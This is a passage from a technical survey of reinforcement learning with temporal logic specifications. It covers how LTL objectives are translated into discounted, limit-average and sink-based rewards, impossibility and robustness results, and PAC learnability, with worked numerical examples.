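3. Make ε positive, but so small that an agent in the waiting state almost certainly stays there for t steps. For those t steps its history is identical to that of an agent that waits forever, so its rewards are identical too, however the reward depends on history. It can gain at most d/2 afterwards. The expected total for a₂ therefore remains below the total for the run to s₁, by nearly d/2 or more.
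4. Reduce p to slightly less than 1. The expected total for a₁ falls slightly but is still the higher of the two. Yet a₁ now satisfies the specification with probability p, and a₂ satisfies it with probability 1.

So for every reward, some T makes the wrong policy optimal. A small change to the proof gives the same result for safety specifications such as "never touch an obstacle".

### Changing the environment as well

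The theorem does not cover methods that also modify the environment, which Alur and colleagues treat separately as sampling-based reductions. A sampling-based reduction constructs a new environment, a reward for it, and a function that turns each policy for the new environment into one for the original. It must be possible to simulate the new environment without knowing T, so each step in it takes either one step in the original environment or none, and the probability of taking one cannot depend on T.

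The product MDP is a reduction of this kind that only adds memory. Another reduction changes the transition probabilities. Suppose a task uses a discount factor of 0.9 in some states and 0.99 in the others, but the learning algorithm accepts only one factor. The reduction uses 0.99 everywhere and adds a sink, a state that gives no reward and that the agent can never leave. From each state with the lower factor, the agent moves to the sink with probability 1 − 0.9/0.99 = 1/11. Otherwise, it takes a normal step and receives 1.1 times the normal reward. The expected reward for the step is unchanged, and later rewards count for 10/11 × 0.99 = 0.9 as much. A program can simulate this just by drawing a random number before it calls the original step function.

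Learning algorithms usually find a policy that is only nearly optimal, so a reduction should also be robust, meaning that a policy close enough to optimal in the new environment should yield one that is close to optimal for the specification. Alur and colleagues prove that, even when the environment can be modified, no reduction of this step-by-step kind from safety specifications to discounted rewards is robust. This is because a tiny change in T can completely change which policies satisfy a specification well, but it changes discounted values only slightly.

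### Limit-average rewards

Discounting fails because later rewards count for less and less. The limit-average reward of a policy is instead the long-run average per step,

lim inf (1/t) · E(r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁) as t → ∞,

where the lim inf, the lowest value that the average keeps returning to, covers cases in which the average never settles. A delay of any finite length has no effect on it.

For reachability, a two-state reward machine is enough. It gives 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step afterwards. A run that reaches the goal has an average reward of 1 and any other run has an average of 0, so the expected average equals the satisfaction probability. In the four-state example, a₁ gets 0.5 and a₂ gets 1, however small ε is. For safety, the machine gives 1 until the first violation and 0 afterwards. Both machines depend only on labels, so each works in every environment.

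"Always Eventually b", which requires b to recur forever, is harder. The obvious reward, 1 whenever b holds, measures how often b recurs, but the formula only requires that b keep recurring. Suppose one action leads with probability 0.9 to a loop where b holds at every second step, and otherwise to a dead end where b never holds. Another action leads with certainty to a loop where b holds once in 100 steps. The first earns 0.45 per step on average and the second 0.01, but the second is better because it satisfies the formula with probability 1 rather than 0.9. A machine could instead give a reward of 1 at every step until 100 steps have passed without b, but it would then stop rewarding a loop where b holds once in 200 steps, which also satisfies the formula.

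Alur and colleagues prove that every machine that reads only labels fails in this way. Their proof uses the machine's cycles. A machine with finitely many states that keeps reading the same label must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats a cycle. A cycle is positive if b holds at every step and negative if b holds at none.

Every positive cycle must have a higher average reward than every negative one. Otherwise the reward would make the wrong action optimal in an environment where one action produces the positive cycle's labels forever and another produces the negative cycle's. The machine has finitely many cycles, so there is a smallest gap d between the average rewards of a positive and a negative cycle.

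Now let the machine run until it enters a set of states that it cannot leave and in which every state is reachable from every other. This set contains a negative cycle. From a state u on that cycle, the label b takes the machine to a state in the set, and some further labels bring it back to u. Let k be the length of the negative cycle and n the length of this detour. Suppose a sequence of labels takes the machine round the negative cycle m times, then through the detour once, and repeats this forever. The sequence satisfies the formula because b holds in every repetition. But with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, its average reward exceeds that of the negative cycle by at most n/(mk + n). If d is 0.1, k is 1 and n is 5, then with m = 95 the excess is at most 0.05, half the gap d.

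The last step is to build an environment around this sequence. Action a₁ leads to a positive cycle with probability p and to a dead end otherwise. Action a₂ always leads to the long sequence. If p is close enough to 1, a₁ has the higher average reward, but a₂ has the higher satisfaction probability.

### Machines that read states and actions

In this argument, the environment is chosen after the machine, so its loop can be made long enough to defeat the machine. But a translation takes S and A as inputs, so it can build a machine for particular states and actions. Alur and colleagues left open whether such a machine could succeed. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that it can for every ω-regular specification. These specifications are the properties of infinite runs that finite automata can recognise, and they include every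 LTL formula.

The reward does need memory. Le and colleagues give the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. Every successful run ends with the car driving elsewhere forever, so under a memoryless reward it earns the same long-run average reward as a car that never visits the station. The policy that fails the task therefore ties with the best ones, even if the designer knows T.

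Their construction is easiest to follow when the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. It starts from the product of the environment with a deterministic automaton for the formula. An end component of the product is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which the agent can remain forever and can get from any state to any other. With probability 1, a run eventually settles in some end component and visits all of its states infinitely often. The component is accepting if such a run satisfies the formula. The task is therefore to reach an accepting end component and then act inside it so that the run satisfies the formula.

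A reward of 1 for every step in an accepting end component can give full reward to a policy that violates the specification. Suppose that a robot in A can either wait there or go to X and come back, and that it must visit X infinitely often. A and X together form an accepting end component, but a robot that waits in A forever also stays inside it and would earn the full reward. Le and colleagues therefore select smaller components with exactly one action per state, which always exist inside the larger ones. Here the selected action in A is "go to X". The machine gives 1 at each step as long as the robot takes the selected actions, and 0 forever once it deviates.

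Two inequalities show that this works. First, a policy's average reward is at most its satisfaction probability, because with probability 1 only a run that stays in a selected component forever earns an average of 1, and such a run satisfies the formula. Second, for every policy there is another whose average reward is at least the first policy's satisfaction probability. This other policy follows the first until it reaches a selected component, then takes the selected actions from then on. The two maxima are therefore equal, and the translation preserves optimal policies. It is also robust, meaning that a policy whose average reward is within some margin of the maximum has a satisfaction probability within that margin of the best possible.

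This result is consistent with the cycle argument. If the way from A to X and back takes 1,000 steps, a machine that reads only labels may be unable to distinguish the long stretch without b from one that never ends. A machine that reads states and actions can check at each step that the robot is still on a route back to X, and gives a reward of 1 on all 1,000 steps. The reward therefore no longer depends on how often b recurs. However, each environment with different states or actions needs its own machine.

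If the possible transitions are unknown, the machine also has to record every transition of the product seen so far. It selects components as if the record were complete, and a new transition gives a robot that has deviated another chance. The product has finitely many transitions, so the record eventually stops growing, and the steps before then do not affect the long-run average. With probability 1, the final record contains every possible outcome of each action that the robot takes infinitely often, so a component in which the robot stays forever is a real one.

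This record makes the machine enormous. The toy warehouse, with four moves, four automaton states and three conceivable destinations for each move, has 48 conceivable transitions and so 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, possible records. If the possible transitions are known, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton. The difficulty may not be limited to this construction. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) describes identifying end components as a fundamental challenge that ordinary average-reward problems do not have.

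### Learning from average rewards

Even with an optimality-preserving translation, we still need an algorithm that can maximise the resulting reward. Most algorithms for average rewards assume that the agent can always get back to any state, so that no mistake is permanent. The translated problems violate this assumption, since a robot that has visited the petrol station twice can never return to a state where it has visited only once.

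Le and colleagues return to discounted rewards for this purpose, but raise the discount factor each round. In round k = 1, 2, 3, ..., their algorithm calls an existing method for discounted rewards with discount factor 1 − 1/k. With probability at least 1 − 1/k², that method returns a policy whose value is within 1/k of the best. The failure probabilities add up to at most about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Once the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the error is small enough, a successful round returns a policy that is also optimal for the average reward. So with probability 1, every policy from some round onwards is optimal for the average reward.

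In the four-state example with ε = 0.001, a₂ has the higher discounted value from round 1,002 onwards. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which rules out only a fixed discount factor. But a learner that does not know ε cannot tell when it has passed round 1,002. The guarantee holds in the limit and gives no stopping time. For specifications without a deadline, no algorithm can give a stopping time that works for every T.

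Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, maximise the average reward without reducing the task to a series of discounted problems. Their basic algorithm needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. It first separates the regions where the agent can move around freely from the states it can only pass through. It then learns the best average reward within each region while also learning whether to stay there or leave for a better region. In the four-state example, the regions are s₁, with an average reward of 1, and s₃, with an average reward of 0, and the algorithm must still learn that a₂ is more likely to lead to s₁. It finds an optimal policy after a finite but unknown time. The algorithm seems well suited to the smaller machine of Le and colleagues, which requires the same knowledge of the environment, although Yu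 and Heidt do not consider logical specifications.

Another approach, in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025), restricts both the environment and the formula. It assumes that every state is reachable from every other, and that adding a finite beginning to a satisfying run never makes it fail. "Eventually reach C" and "Always Eventually b" meet the second condition, but "never touch an obstacle" does not. Under these assumptions, the best satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1. The simple reward of 1 for each accepting transition of the automaton is then usable, because there are no dead ends to make frequent success riskier than rare success.

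The automaton itself can still get stuck, for instance after a wrong guess about which half of an "or" the agent will satisfy. Kazemi and colleagues give the agent an extra action that, for a penalty, returns the automaton to its initial state without resetting the environment. The agent can then learn in one continuous run, whereas Le and colleagues need a simulator that can reset the environment. The penalty must be large enough to stop the agent from using the action forever, and how large depends on the unknown *T*. The guarantee covers only policies that choose actions from the current state of the product alone. For "Eventually Always *a*", a policy with unlimited memory could see *a* once and reset the automaton, see it twice and reset, then three times, and so on. This policy has the same average reward as one that stays at *a* forever, but it fails the specification because it leaves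 *a* infinitely often.

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with two earlier translations to discounted rewards on ten small problems, without environment resets. They tried 200 random parameter settings for each method on each problem. Their method found an optimal policy on every problem with at least some settings, while the earlier ones failed on many problems with every setting. When the earlier methods could reset the environment and all parameters were tuned by hand, the learning times were comparable. Their method took 1.0 second on a small frozen-lake grid, against 20.2 and 9.9 for the earlier ones, but 16.4 seconds on the problem "doublegrid", against 3.5 and 3.1. A penalty of 1 was enough on eight of the ten problems, but one needed 150.

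## Rewards for tasks that never end

Suppose that the warehouse robot goes on patrol. It must visit X and E infinitely often and never enter O:

Always Eventually X ∧ Always Eventually E ∧ Always ¬O.

No finite run completes this task, so there is no final step to reward. The limit-average translation can handle such formulas, but it needs an enormous reward machine if the possible transitions are unknown. Most methods for recurring tasks instead use some form of discounting and reward the robot each time the automaton registers progress. As with average rewards, the total reward must not depend on how often the robot succeeds.

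### Büchi automata and the agent's guesses

A Büchi automaton reads an infinite run and accepts it if the run makes accepting transitions (or, in some papers, visits accepting states) infinitely often. Three states are enough for the patrol:

- q₀: the robot must go to X next. The label X leads to q₁.
- q₁: the robot must go to E next. The label E leads back to q₀, and this transition is accepting.
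- q₂: the robot has entered O. The label O leads here from q₀ and q₁, and no label leads out.

This automaton is deterministic, but some formulas have no deterministic Büchi automaton. An example is Eventually Always C, which requires the robot to eventually stay in C forever. Suppose a deterministic automaton for this formula existed. If the robot stays in C long enough, the automaton must reach an accepting state. If the robot then leaves C for one step and returns, the automaton must eventually reach an accepting state again, and the robot can leave again. If this continues forever, the automaton accepts a run that violates the formula, because the robot never settles in C.

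Deterministic Rabin automata can express every LTL formula. Each automaton has pairs of sets of states, and it accepts a run that, for at least one pair, visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. In 2014 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues turned each pair into a separate reward function, with a penalty for the first set and a reward for the second. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives a four-cell grid where this method fails. The agent must settle in either of two good cells and avoid a bad one. Moving from the start leads to one of the good cells at random, so an agent that moves once and then rests always succeeds. But the automaton has a separate pair for each good cell. An agent rewarded for the first pair gets no reward for resting in the second cell, so it moves on and may end up in the bad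 one. If all the probabilities are one half, the best policy for either reward function succeeds only two thirds of the time.

The usual choice is now a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA). It has two parts, with all the accepting states in the second. Within each part, every label leads from a given state to exactly one next state. The only choices are jumps, which read no label and lead from the first part to the second. For Eventually Always C, the automaton stays in state 0 and may jump at any time to state 1, which is accepting. The jump is a guess that the robot will stay in C from then on. The automaton remains in state 1 as long as the robot is in C and otherwise moves to state 2, a dead end.

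Someone has to make this guess, and the agent is in the best position to do it because it controls the robot. In the product MDP, each jump therefore becomes an extra action. It changes the automaton's state from q to q′ and leaves the environment's state s alone:

T′((s, q), jump to q′, (s, q′)) = 1.

The agent learns when to jump the same way it learns where to go. A wrong guess cannot be undone until the next episode, so the agent should wait until it knows how any relevant random event has turned out. A wrong guess can make the automaton reject a run that satisfies the formula, but no guess can make it accept a run that violates it. Hahn and colleagues use a translation whose automata also guarantee that some policy on the product achieves the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula. Not every nondeterministic automaton guarantees this, because the right guess may depend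 on future events. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also uses LDBAs, after describing the problems with both Rabin and general Büchi automata.

### A fixed reward for each accepting visit

The simplest reward is a fixed amount for each visit to an accepting state. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018), in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of it for automata with several accepting sets, all of which a run must visit infinitely often. The patrol would have one set for arrivals in X and one for arrivals in E. Their algorithm keeps a list of the sets that the agent still has to visit, called the accepting frontier, and gives

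R = r > 0 if the new automaton state is in the frontier, and R = 0 otherwise.

It then removes the visited set from the frontier. Once the agent has visited the last set, a new round begins with all the sets except that one. A robot that sits in X therefore collects one reward and must go to E for the next. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019) keeps this design, but a set stays in the frontier if it is the only one left.

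On a 5 × 5 grid with a task of the same form as the patrol, Hasanbeig and colleagues needed 50 iterations to find the trajectories that an earlier Rabin-based method had found after 600. Separate accepting sets also help because the agent receives rewards more often. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction* (2020), a robot that got a reward at every base station learned faster than one whose automaton registered only complete rounds. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) also rewards progress towards the accepting sets. A second list records the intermediate automaton states the agent has not yet visited in the current round, so the agent can't earn rewards by moving back and forth between two of them.

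Hasanbeig and colleagues state as a theorem that the policy with the highest expected discounted reward also has the highest satisfaction probability. This cannot be true in general. Suppose that there are two routes between X and E. The detour takes ten steps and is safe. The shortcut takes two steps, but on each trip the robot has a 1% chance of drifting into O. A robot that always takes the shortcut will enter O eventually, so its satisfaction probability is 0, while that of the detour is 1. With a reward of 1 for each arrival, the values are:

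| Discount factor γ | Detour | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 4.50 |
| 0.99 | 9.55 | 33.0 |
| 0.999 | 99.6 | 82.6 |

At 0.9, the discount factor that Hasanbeig and colleagues used in their main experiments, the shortcut looks more than seven times as good.

A higher γ solves the problem here because the shortcut's danger recurs, but it does not help if the danger comes only once. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) compares two actions. Action A leads to a loop with an accepting state at every second step. Action B leads with probability α to a loop where every step is accepting, and otherwise to a dead end. A has value 1/(1 − γ²) and B has value α/(1 − γ), so B has the higher value whenever α is greater than 1/(1 + γ). For α = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, B's value is 90 and A's is about 50, although A always succeeds. Raising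 γ makes the problem worse because it lowers the threshold for α towards one half.

### A sink after accepting visits

Hahn and colleagues remove the effect of frequency by changing the environment. After each accepting transition, the simulator ends the episode with probability 1 − ζ by moving the agent to a sink, and otherwise continues as normal. The agent earns 1 for reaching the sink and nothing for anything else. A run that would make k accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability

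1 − ζᵏ,

and a run that would make infinitely many reaches it with probability 1, however long the robot takes between them. So the reward no longer favours frequent visits over rare ones.

In the patrol, the detour reaches the sink with probability 1. On the shortcut, the robot completes a round safely with probability 0.99² = 0.9801, and it reaches the sink before O with probability 0.83 for ζ = 0.9 and 0.33 for ζ = 0.99, so the detour is better in both cases. Hahn and colleagues prove that every ζ between 0 and 1 gives the right answer whenever some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. A policy is certain to reach the sink only if it is also certain to satisfy the formula.

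If no policy is certain to succeed, ζ can change which policy the agent prefers. Suppose policy 1 makes 10 accepting visits and then fails, while policy 2 succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise makes no accepting visits. Policy 2 reaches the sink with probability 0.5 whatever ζ is, and policy 1 reaches it with probability 1 − ζ¹⁰. When ζ = 0.9, policy 1's probability is about 0.65, so the agent prefers it even though it always fails. When ζ = 0.99, that probability falls to about 0.10, and the agent correctly prefers policy 2. The preference switches at ζ ≈ 0.933, where ζ¹⁰ = 0.5.

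The general theorem states that a threshold below 1 exists, above which every policy that is optimal for the sink is also optimal for the formula. The proof compares two quantities. Let f be the largest expected number of accepting transitions, under any policy and from any starting state, before a run settles into the part of the environment where it will stay. Let δ be the difference in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best. Since 1 − ζᵏ is at most k(1 − ζ), the sink overestimates a policy's satisfaction probability by at most (1 − ζ)f, and it never underestimates it. The ranking at the top is therefore correct if

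(1 − ζ)f < δ.

With f = 10 and δ = 0.5, any ζ above 0.95 is safe, which is slightly stricter than necessary.

Both f and δ depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. Suppose that a robot can either patrol a route on which it enters O with probability c per round, or gamble once on a door that leads to a safe circuit half the time and to a dead end otherwise. The patrol has a satisfaction probability of 0 for every positive c. Yet the sink gives the patrol the higher score unless ζ is greater than 1 − c/(1 − c), which is roughly 1 − c, so for any ζ the designer picks, the patrol scores higher when c is small enough. For c = 0.01, ζ = 0.99 is just large enough to favor the door. For c = 0.001, the same ζ gives the patrol a score of 0.91 against 0.5 for the door.

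Setting ζ extremely close to 1 has a drawback too. For ζ = 0.999, a robot that patrols perfectly completes 1,000 rounds on average before it receives any reward.

Hahn and colleagues tested the sink with Q-learning on 21 small models, with 3 to 122 states, and confirmed the learned probabilities using a model checker with full access to each environment. In 19 of the models the best satisfaction probability was 1, so in theory ζ hardly mattered. It did matter in practice in one of these, called "deferred", where the agent chose between two chains of states. The first chain had accepting transitions throughout but ended in a region with none, while the second had none until it reached a region that satisfied the formula. With ζ near 0, Q-learning estimated the same value for both chains after 20,000 episodes, so the policy chose between them at random and succeeded half the time. At higher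 ζ the policy picked the second chain and always succeeded, though the estimate for the first chain did not fall to its true value of 0 until ζ was 0.9999.

### Two discount factors

A reward that does not depend on time can also leave the agent with no reason to act. Hahn and colleagues mention a state with two actions, one that makes an accepting transition and one that does nothing, both leading back to the same state. Doing nothing has a value of 1, since the agent can always make the accepting transition later, so the two actions tie. An agent that breaks the tie the wrong way every time waits forever. Mungojerrie, the software that Hahn and colleagues built for their experiments, avoids this by choosing at random among the tied actions. (*Mungojerrie* (2021), a later description of the tool, offers a choice of several reward schemes.)

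Q-learning has a related problem if there is no discounting. When a robot waits in A and earns nothing, the update moves its estimate for waiting towards the best estimate available in A, which may be that same number. If all estimates start at 1, nothing ever lowers them. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore discount every step, but with two different factors. They drop the sink and define the reward and the discount for each state s of the product as follows:

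- If s is accepting, the reward is 1 − γ_B and the discount is γ_B.
- Otherwise, the reward is 0 and the discount is γ.

The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the discounts of all the states before it. The factor γ has to approach 1 much faster than γ_B does. Formally, γ_B is a function of γ such that

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0 as γ → 1.

One function that meets this condition is γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ).

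To see why the condition is necessary, consider a robot that returns to an accepting state every n steps forever. Its value v at that state satisfies v = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B γⁿ⁻¹ v, so

v = (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γⁿ⁻¹).

The value v should be close to 1, since the robot is certain to succeed. If both factors are 0.99 and n is 20, v is only 0.05. If γ is 0.99999 instead, as in the experiments by Bozkurt and colleagues, v is 0.98. But with these settings a robot that needs 1,000 steps per round gets only 0.50, so a policy that fails 40% of the time but has short rounds would get a higher value.

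Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of every policy approaches its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1. A finite environment has only finitely many policies that choose a fixed action in each product state, so beyond some γ the policy with the highest value is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Like the threshold for ζ, this γ depends on the gap between the best and next-best policies and on how long the rounds take. Kazemi and colleagues point out that most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as the discount factor approaches 1.

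The experiments used grids in which the robot moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. In the first task, it had to reach one of several safe cells and stay there without entering an unsafe cell. The shortest route carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell, and after 100,000 episodes the robot had learned a longer route with no risk. In the second task, a robot in a nursery had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, and it had to notify an adult if it had woken the baby. The LDBA had 47 states and the product had 940. Bozkurt and colleagues report that the robot learned to move correctly between the baby, the adult and the charger.

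### Eventual discounting

Voloshin and colleagues simplify this scheme by not discounting at all between accepting visits. The agent earns 1 for each accepting visit, and only these visits reduce the weight of later rewards:

V(π) = E( Σ Γᵢ · 1[step i is accepting] ), where Γᵢ = γ^(number of accepting visits before step i).

They call this eventual discounting. In the comparison above, A now has a value of 1/(1 − γ) and B a value of α/(1 − γ), so A is better for every γ.

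A run with k accepting visits earns 1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by 1 − γ gives 1 − γᵏ, the probability of reaching the sink when ζ = γ, so the two methods rank policies identically. Eventual discounting gives the reward at every accepting visit rather than once at a random time, which makes the learning signal less noisy, but it has the same problem with policies 1 and 2. For γ = 0.9, the policy that makes 10 visits and then fails still scores higher.

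The main theorem bounds the resulting loss. If π_γ is the best policy under eventual discounting and p* is the highest possible satisfaction probability, then

p* − J^φ(π_γ) ≤ 2 log(1/γ) · m,

where m is the largest value, over all policies, of the expected number of accepting visits in a failing run. In the example m is 10. For γ = 0.99 the bound is 0.20, which is enough to rule out policy 1, because choosing it would lose 0.5. For γ = 0.9 the bound is 2.1, which says nothing about a probability. The result holds for any fixed γ, whereas Bozkurt and colleagues state theirs as a limit. But m depends on the unknown transition probabilities, just as f does for the sink. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe eventual discounting as preserving optimal behaviour, which is true only if γ is high enough for the environment.

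When there are infinitely many policies, as in continuous environments, m can be infinite. Some policies may then patrol correctly for an arbitrarily long time and still eventually fail. Voloshin and colleagues suspect this is unavoidable without strong assumptions about the environment, though they note that an agent misled in this way at least chooses a policy that is hard to distinguish from a successful one.

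Rewards are still rare early in training, so the paper adds LTL-guided counterfactual experience replay (LCER), a method for reusing experience. Like CRM for reward machines, LCER copies each real step once for every automaton state. It also generates the jumps that the agent could have made, which require no new interaction with the environment because they do not affect it. For algorithms that learn from whole runs, it generates complete alternative runs with different starting states and jump times. Voloshin and colleagues tested LCER on two grids, a continuous plane and a simple driving simulator, and it sped up learning in all but the driving task. In the continuous tasks, they judged success by inspecting the final trajectories, since measuring the probability of satisfying a formula forever is an open problem there. Inspecting trajectories gives weaker evidence than the model checking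 by Hahn and colleagues.

### Patrolling with a second objective

A recurring task leaves the agent a lot of freedom, since visiting X once an hour satisfies the formula just as well as visiting it once a minute. Kazemi and colleagues use this freedom to pursue a second objective. For example, the robot might earn money for every step it spends at A, and the user might want it to earn as much as possible on average while keeping up the patrol.

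Kazemi and colleagues' reward machine has two modes. In the normal mode, the agent receives the second reward. At each step, with a small probability β, the machine switches to a reminder mode, in which every step carries a penalty until the automaton makes an accepting transition. The agent can cancel the reminder by accepting a larger penalty. If this penalty is large enough, doing the patrol is better than cancelling, and if β is small, the reminders are too rare to reduce the average reward much. They prove that, for small enough β and large enough penalties, the best policy satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability and comes within any chosen margin of the best average reward. The proof requires the same assumptions as their basic method, including that the agent can always get back to any state.

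A policy with finite memory can't always eliminate that margin. The robot at A would do best to keep patrolling forever but less and less often, so that the share of its time spent on patrols approaches zero. It would need unlimited memory to track the growing intervals. In seven small problems, the learned policies satisfied the formula with probability 1. The average reward was 0.999 in the problem where the best possible value was 1. In the other six, the best possible value was 0 and the results were between −0.1 and 0.004.

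### Changing the meaning of the formula

In all these constructions the formula keeps its original meaning, and the designer has to choose a parameter without knowing what value is safe. Another approach is to build the discounting into the formula, so that the parameter becomes part of the task. Michael Littman and colleagues did this in 2017 with geometric LTL, in which every temporal operator expires with a fixed probability 1 − λ at each step. The formula "eventually g" is true if the robot reaches g before the operator expires, so reaching g at step t succeeds with probability λᵗ. The formula "always ¬o" is true if no collision happens before the operator expires, so a run whose first collision is at step t satisfies it with probability 1 − λᵗ.

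Discounted LTL gives these two formulas the same values without random deadlines. It assigns every run a value between 0 and 1. Eventually g is worth λᵗ if the robot first reaches g at step t, and Always ¬o is worth 1 − λᵗ if the first collision is at step t. For longer formulas, "and" takes the lower of two values and "or" the higher. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023), also by Alur and colleagues, studies how to learn policies that maximise the expected value. The best policy may need infinite memory if different operators have different discount factors, but if all the factors are the same, the formula compiles into a reward machine with ordinary discounted rewards.

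In the four-state example, discounted LTL ranks the actions in the same order as a discounted reward. With ε = 0.001 and λ = 0.99, the formula Eventually s₁ has an expected value of 0.495 under the risky a₁ and 0.089 under the slow but certain a₂. Preferring a₁ is a mistake under ordinary LTL but correct under discounted LTL, because the user has asked for the robot to arrive soon.

The user gains a task whose meaning does not depend on the environment. λ does not have to exceed a hidden threshold, and a small change in the transition probabilities changes a policy's value only slightly. This also lets the user say in advance how many samples are enough.

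The main loss is that the formula no longer describes what happens forever. Under discounted LTL, the value of Always φ is the lowest value of

1 − λᵗ(1 − vₜ)

over all steps t, where vₜ is the value of φ from step t onwards. Failures therefore count for less the later they happen. Take Always Eventually X with λ = 0.99, and a robot that visits X every 20 steps, starting at step 20. The lowest value occurs at the very beginning, when the robot still has 20 steps to go, and is 0.99²⁰, or 0.82. If the robot stops patrolling after 1,000 steps, the failure only brings the expression down to 0.99996 at that point. The run as a whole is still worth 0.82, exactly as much as one in which the robot patrols forever.

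The value is also harder to interpret than a satisfaction probability. A policy with an expected value of 0.8 may succeed quickly 80% of the time, or succeed every time after a delay. The right λ also depends on the length of a time step, so a robot that makes decisions twice as often needs √λ instead of λ. Using one λ for the whole formula is also restrictive. With λ = 0.99, a robot has to reach X within a few hundred steps to get much credit, but a collision at step 500 only lowers the value of Always ¬O to 0.993. A user who wants prompt deliveries and lasting safety needs two different values of λ, and then the best policy may again require infinite memory.

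## What can be guaranteed from a finite number of samples

Several of the rewards for recurring tasks are correct only if a parameter is close enough to 1, and how close depends on the unknown transition function T. For most temporal logic formulas, no algorithm, even one without rewards, can guarantee a good policy after a finite number of steps unless the user knows more about the environment.

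### PAC guarantees and convergence in the limit

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. A policy is ε-optimal if its satisfaction probability is at most ε below the best possible. An algorithm is PAC for a specification φ if there is a function N such that, in every environment, it returns an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ after

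N(|S|, |A|, |φ|, 1/ε, 1/δ)

samples. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |φ| is the length of the formula, and a sample is one observed transition. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, at least 90% of training runs must end with a policy within 0.05 of the best. T is not one of the inputs to N, so the user can work out N before training starts and stop after that many steps. The algorithm is efficient if N is a polynomial.

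Alur and colleagues use a slightly different version, in which the algorithm outputs a policy at every step and at most N of these policies may fail to be ε-optimal. These failures can occur at any step, but this does not affect the results below.

Convergence in the limit is a weaker guarantee. It means that, with probability 1, the satisfaction probability of the n-th policy approaches the best possible value as n grows. It does not guarantee the quality of the policy at any particular n, so an algorithm can converge even if it outputs useless policies for the first trillion steps.

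### Robustness

For discounted rewards, algorithms with both kinds of guarantee exist, partly because discounted rewards are robust. An objective is robust if, for every environment and every ε > 0, there is some x > 0 such that if we change each transition probability by at most x, any policy that is optimal in the changed environment is still ε-optimal in the original. A learner never finds out the exact probabilities, but if the objective is robust, it can estimate them closely enough and compute the best policy for the estimate.

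Temporal logic specifications are not robust in general. For example, an agent might have the task "always b" and be in a state s₀ where b holds. In the original environment, action a₁ keeps the agent in s₀ with certainty, and action a₂ leads to a dead end where b is false. In the changed environment, a₁ leads to the dead end with probability x, and a₂ leads with probability x to a safe state where b holds forever.

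An agent that always takes a₁ satisfies the formula with probability 1 in the original environment. In the changed environment, it still has b after t steps with probability (1 − x)ᵗ, which approaches 0 as t grows, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0. The best policy in the changed environment takes a₂ immediately and succeeds with probability x, but it always fails in the original environment. This holds however small x is. Alur and colleagues use a similar example, adapted from Littman and colleagues' paper on geometric LTL.

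Suppose instead that the agent earns 1 at every step where b holds, with a discount factor of 0.99. For x = 0.0001, always taking a₁ has an expected discounted return of 100 in the original environment and 99.0 in the changed one. If the task is to keep b true for only 100 steps, the same policy succeeds with probability 1 in the original environment and 0.99 in the changed one. Discounting and deadlines both limit the effect of an event that is very unlikely at any one step.

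### The finitary theorem

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning it has a finite horizon H. Around the same time, Alur and colleagues proved that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications, and noted that their proof can be adapted to reachability. Their result leaves open whether some formulas in the class are learnable. The theorem of Yang and colleagues applies to each formula separately, so it rules out every non-finitary formula. It also covers learners that can sample a transition from any state, which is more than reset() and step() allow.

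The proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. In both, the agent starts in a state g and the task is Eventually h. In the first environment, action a₁ leads from g to h with probability p, action a₂ leads from g to a dead end q with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. The second environment swaps the two actions. In either environment, an agent that keeps taking the right action succeeds with probability 1, however small p is.

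1. Whatever the agent does, it leaves g with probability p at each step, and its last action in g determines whether it goes to h or q. An action that leads to h in one environment leads to q in the other. For any policy, the satisfaction probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to 1. If ε is less than 1/2, no policy is ε-optimal in both.
2. Suppose that no sample shows the agent leaving g. Such data are equally likely in both environments, so the learner chooses its policy in the same way in both. In at least one of them, its chance of choosing an ε-optimal policy is at most 1/2.
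3. The probability that none of N samples shows the agent leaving g is at least (1 − p)^N. In that environment, the learner therefore fails with probability at least (1 − p)^N/2.
4. A PAC algorithm may fail with probability at most δ. So (1 − p)^N ≤ 2δ, which means that

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

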